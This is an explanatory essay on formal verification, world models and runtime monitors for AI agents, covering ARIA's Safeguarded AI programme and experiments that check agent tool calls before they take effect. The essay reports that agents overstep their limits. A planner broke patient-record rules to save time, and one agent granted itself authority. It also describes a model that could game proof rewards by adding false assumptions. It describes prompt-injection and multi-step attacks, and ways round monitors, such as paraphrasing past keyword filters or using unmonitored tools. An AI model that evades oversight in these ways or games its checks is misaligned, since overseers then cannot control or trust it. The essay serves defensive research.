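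Suppose a car's commands for acceleration and braking take effect either in full or at half strength. At 20 metres per second, it must initially plan to start braking about 83 metres from a wall, in case the half-strength model is correct. If it then commands braking of 5 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second and its speed drops by 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.25, it can discard that model and wait until about 43 metres from the wall to brake. A version of the algorithm deliberately chooses such informative actions, provided they are safe under all the remaining models.

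Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the original candidate models is accurate. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control whose acceleration commands were multiplied by an unknown factor. Over 1,000 training runs, it had no safety violations and avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method that used a single model. They designed the set of candidates to include the true model, so the experiment does not show what happens when every candidate is wrong.

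The published algorithm permits any action that is safe under all the remaining models. Once every model has been ruled out, all actions meet this condition vacuously, so the algorithm permits everything, including unsafe actions. Engineers should add a rule that switches to an independent fallback when no models remain.

The basic algorithm also never restores a discarded model. If a car rules out weak brakes on a dry road and then reaches ice, it no longer has the model it needs. In a variant for tasks with several stages, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models at the start of each stage. A car could do the same whenever the road surface might have changed, but it would then have to drive cautiously until it had tested its brakes again.

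If every candidate is false, engineers have to revise the model and verify the system again. Every other car with the same software relies on the same false assumption, so the manufacturer has to decide whether to restrict those cars or take them off the road until the new proof is ready.

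## Applying these checks to language-model agents and world models

The cruise control receives one of 16 inputs at each step, so a model checker can try them all. A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model reads text and decides which software tools to call. Its next input might be an email, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different 20-word emails. Engineers therefore have to reduce the text to a few facts, such as "this message contains a medical record", and write a program that decides when each fact is true. That program has the same role as the cruise control's abstraction engine, but it can fail in many more ways than a pedal sensor can.

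The list of facts also keeps changing. An agent can summarise a confidential file, creating a new, unlabelled document, or open a connection that lets data reach a new place. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating such agents. It notes that testers usually hold operating conditions stable and state requirements as properties of inputs and outputs. But an agent's behaviour depends on outside services, changing data and people's replies, and a requirement such as "escalate appropriately" depends on context. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with behaviour that drifts over time, compared with 105 on how agents behave in general. One reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure the amount of published research, not its quality.

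### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

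A world model in this sense is an environment model with a far larger subject, which might include human bodies, markets or computer networks. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate. They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | What describes the world |
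|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit. The assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which engineers test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
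| 5 | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The cruise control's proof against all sixteen inputs resembles Level 5 and shares its drawback. The proof covers only the agent's beliefs, because few properties of the road itself hold in every possible world. A single system can mix levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

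Engineers can write some world models by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers. For more complex environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program that people can read. Another approach is to learn a distribution over candidate models from data, so predictions become less certain where data are scarce.

One suggestion for modelling people is to list a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and have the verifier check all of them. This is an over-approximation and, as usual, it can make the check too strict. Someone who asks a chatbot about cleaning products could use the answer to clean a sink or to make a poisonous gas. If the model allows every use, hardly any informative answer passes. The engineer then has to exclude some uses, and that exclusion is a structured abstraction of the user.

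### Whether such a proof transfers to the physical world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to turn those proofs into guarantees about it. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Their guarantee covered design faults in the program, but not the landing itself or a defective transistor. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, removing every software failure would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

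Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need measurements of the body's starting state, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone cannot supply them. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by another critic, compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The talk favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

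A reader objected, in a reply to Dickson, that this is a harder problem than the one Dalrymple and colleagues set. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A program can compare each requested sequence with a list of those pathogens without modelling a human body. This narrower property is much easier to prove, but it doesn't cover pathogens that are not on the list.

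Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the general objection that the world is too complex to model:

- *Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.* This is true, and it is a good reason to write the model down. It does not show that a proof from doubtful assumptions adds much assurance.
- *An AI could carry out complicated harmful plans reliably only if the world were predictable enough to model.* This reply is weaker. An attacker has to predict the results of one plan and may be able to try again, while a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong. The accurate model might also exist only inside a neural network, where nobody can audit it.
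- *The guarantee can allow for errors in the model.* If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, that formula gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Keeping 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. The formula applies only if ε is an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε is instead an average over all runs, the guaranteed minimum is 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps at ε = 0.001.

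Dalrymple and colleagues also propose checking the model during operation. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors test the world model's assumptions, and if one fails, a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions takes over. As with the Simplex architecture, this helps only while the backup can still prevent the harm, which is often possible with a car but not with a virus that has already spread.

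Dickson's last objection is that a customer with a proof about a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. With an online chatbot, the customer can't inspect the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues point to hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. That would help guard against later changes to a machine, but someone would still have to establish that the original machine matched its description.

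### The British programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, runs the main programme based on these ideas. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann now leads it.

According to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. ARIA has moved £18 million from developing specialised AI to building tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected many of the specialised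 abilities to appear in general-purpose models anyway.

ARIA is continuing its first round of projects on physical systems, but it also dropped a planned second round and chose cybersecurity as its main application. Verified software already has a good record in cybersecurity. In an earlier American programme, attackers failed to break formally verified components on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall. Firewalls suit these methods because data packets arrive as strings of bits, so a proof can cover every possible packet without assuming anything about the sender.

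ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and does not report that world models failed. But the change of direction leaves the hardest part of the original proposal, guarantees for AI acting in the open physical world, mostly untested. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The plan includes run-time monitors that compare observations with the environment model, and lists Dickson's problem of matching a proof to the right system as an open challenge.

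### Planners that find the model's errors

Searching for the best plan can make a rare modelling error much more likely to affect an agent's choice. Suppose an agent plans changes to a company's computer system, and its world model is wrong about one plan in 1,000. For each of those plans, the model predicts a safe and unusually quick result, but the plan would delete the backups. If the agent compares n plans and chooses the one with the best prediction, it picks a faulty plan whenever the search includes at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

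| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a faulty plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

By the 3/n rule, a model with this error rate could pass a test on 3,000 random plans, yet a planner using it to compare 1,000 plans could choose the wrong one on most tasks.

The example assumes that the errors make plans look better. If the errors were unrelated to the predicted result, the chance would stay at 0.1% no matter how many plans the agent compared. But a model that omits a drawback makes every plan with that drawback look better than it is, so many real errors will be dangerous in this way. The robot that parked in its obstacle's corner exploited such an omission, because its specification didn't penalize blocking the obstacle.

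Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so when an AI optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. They want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that an agent could stop at the first plan that passes instead of continuing to optimise.

This works well if many plans are good. But suppose only one plan in 10,000 meets a demanding specification, and the model wrongly passes one faulty plan in 1,000. Then about ten of every eleven plans that pass are faulty, and stopping early does not help.

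The ε in the formula must therefore hold for the plans the agent selects, which may be very different from the plans engineers tested the model on. If selection raises ε from 0.0001 to 0.02, the guarantee over 100 steps falls from 99% to 13%.

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that arranged simulated medical evacuations to take as little time as possible. Its model of the world included travel times and the available tools but not the rules about who may receive a patient's records. The planner broke those rules in 77% of 400 simulated missions. When a monitor checked each action first, the planner never broke them, and the 95% interval for the true rate extends up to 1%.

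The researchers varied whether the fastest hospital was a forbidden one, so 77% is not an estimate for real missions. They also did not compare planners by how thoroughly they searched, so the experiment does not measure the effect in the table. It does show that, even without an attacker, trying to save time can lead a planner to break a rule it has no information about.

The monitor had a cost. The planner delivered the record in every mission without it and in 85% with it. In the missions it abandoned, it could reach no permitted hospital. A monitor that refused every action would also have prevented every violation, so a safety property alone is not enough. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, writes the full requirement as

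L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

where L_min is the set of behaviours that the system must be able to produce, L_system the set it can produce, and L_max the set it may produce. The containment argument deals only with the right-hand half. The delivery rate is rough evidence about the left-hand half.

### Checking tool calls before they take effect

Harmful results often come from several tool calls that look harmless one at a time. In the main example from Kekatos and colleagues, an agent makes four calls:

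1. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the front line.
3. It amends the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the written description now mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

An aircraft with a medical marking must not carry ammunition, so the monitor should refuse the fourth call. To do so, it needs the aircraft's destination, a stored record of the marking and a correct interpretation of the cargo description.

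The system translates each tool call into an event that records the time, who acted, the tool, its arguments and any labels. One monitor checks where people and data are and where they could go. Another checks what happened earlier and how long ago, and a third checks the text. Before a call takes effect, the system applies it to a copy of the world model, runs the three monitors and undoes the change. The real call goes ahead only if the result is acceptable. This resembles ModelPlex's decision check, but for a tool call rather than a braking command.

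The location monitor treats hospitals, landing zones and computer networks as points on a graph. Opening a data-sharing channel adds a connection, and the monitor blocks the channel if patient records could then reach a forbidden network. Kekatos and colleagues prove that no single formula in the temporal logic they use for timing can express this rule for graphs of every size. An engineer could list all the paths in advance for a small fixed network, but the agent changes the network as it works.

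They tested the system on nine attacks and nine legitimate tasks:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks with a refused call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one monitor | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| The best pair (location and text) | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, refusing definite violations | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, refusing suspected violations too | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
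| Each call judged alone | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

These results support remembering earlier calls, but they are biased in the system's favor because the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules. With only nine attacks, the 95% interval for their true success rate extends to 29.9%. In 400 randomly varied scenarios from the same families, the full system missed no attack and refused no legitimate task, which lowers the upper limit for missed attacks to 1.8%. That limit applies to variations on known attacks and is weak evidence about new kinds. The checks took about 5 microseconds per event, which is negligible next to a language model's response time.

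A smaller experiment used a real language model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and planted a malicious instruction in its input. The model reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitors and in none of 12 with them. The monitors blocked an average of 4.6 calls per run even without a malicious instruction, so they may slow down legitimate work considerably.

The translation into events still relies on several assumptions. The text monitor only looks for words from a fixed list, so anyone who paraphrases can evade it. The other two monitors can then miss violations too, because their rules about patient records apply only to text the system has recognised as a patient record. If one call creates several facts, the translator must give them all the same time, or the time limits in the rules will drift without any error message.

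Every important action must also pass through the monitors. In the first version, three tools could place a patient record without triggering the location check, so the agent could open a forbidden channel while no record existed and create the record afterwards. The agent could also grant itself the authority a rule required. The researchers fixed both faults, added a test that tries every tool able to place a record, and now accept authority only from someone other than the agent. They admit they may have missed other gaps.

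MonPoly, an independent monitoring program, agreed with the timing monitor at all 32 points compared in the medical scenarios, but it did not check the location or text monitors. The experiments also could not reveal a tool that behaves differently from its description, because the monitors read the same world model that served as the simulated world. On a real computer network, engineers would need something like ModelPlex's motion check to compare each call's result with the prediction.

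*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes Pro2Guard, which monitors the language model's behaviour more directly. It models an agent as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. Those probabilities are further assumptions, and they may change with a new version of the language model.

### Letting language models write assumptions and monitors

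Organisations write most of their requirements in ordinary language, and translating them into formal logic is slow and error-prone. Ferrando, who helped develop the trace-expression method, sees this translation as a good use for language models. Cohen and Peled, for example, had a language model draft monitors from English descriptions and improved the drafts through repeated checks. In other tools, a language model suggests invariants and a separate program rejects incorrect ones.

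Assumptions suggested by a language model need more caution than invariants, because a false invariant makes the proof fail, while a false assumption can make it succeed. ARIA's Dalrymple argues that AI systems will find a trusted proof checker harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof must cover every case. This holds only for the steps in the proof, since the checker accepts the premises without testing them. A language model rewarded for each finished proof could learn to add whatever assumption makes the proof work. Engineers can let it write proofs freely, but they should treat every new assumption as a claim that needs evidence.

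*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends checking whether a specification written by a language model has valid syntax and consistent types, whether anything can satisfy it, whether each part traces back to a requirement, and whether it fits observed behaviour. These checks catch many mistakes, but a specification can pass most of them and still have the wrong meaning.

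For example, a rule might say that the agent may release a patient's record only with authority for that patient. A language model might translate it as "every release must follow a grant of authority". This formula is valid, satisfiable and easy to trace to the rule, but it allows the agent to release one patient's record with authority for another, which was one of the nine attacks. To find the mistake, somebody has to read the formula closely or test it on a run where the authority is for the wrong patient.

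People make similar mistakes. In the system that Kekatos and colleagues built, one rule looked up authority by the name of the receiving partner and another by the type of network. As a result, the monitor refused all 33 legitimate requests of one kind. Randomly generated test cases exposed the error, which the researchers' own test cases had missed. The useful comparison is therefore to give language models and human engineers the same requirements and run the same tests on what they produce. Ferrando's paper sets out a research agenda and reports no such comparison.

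Ferrando also suggests using language models while a system runs. A model trained on driving records might predict that a car near a pedestrian crossing is about to brake, which could help a monitor reach a verdict sooner. He wants the monitor to remain formal and to discard predictions it cannot verify, and he warns that a language model may respond too slowly for a car or a medical robot. Predictions that can only bring an alarm forward may cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation, whereas if predictions can cancel an alarm, the safety argument depends on the language model being right.
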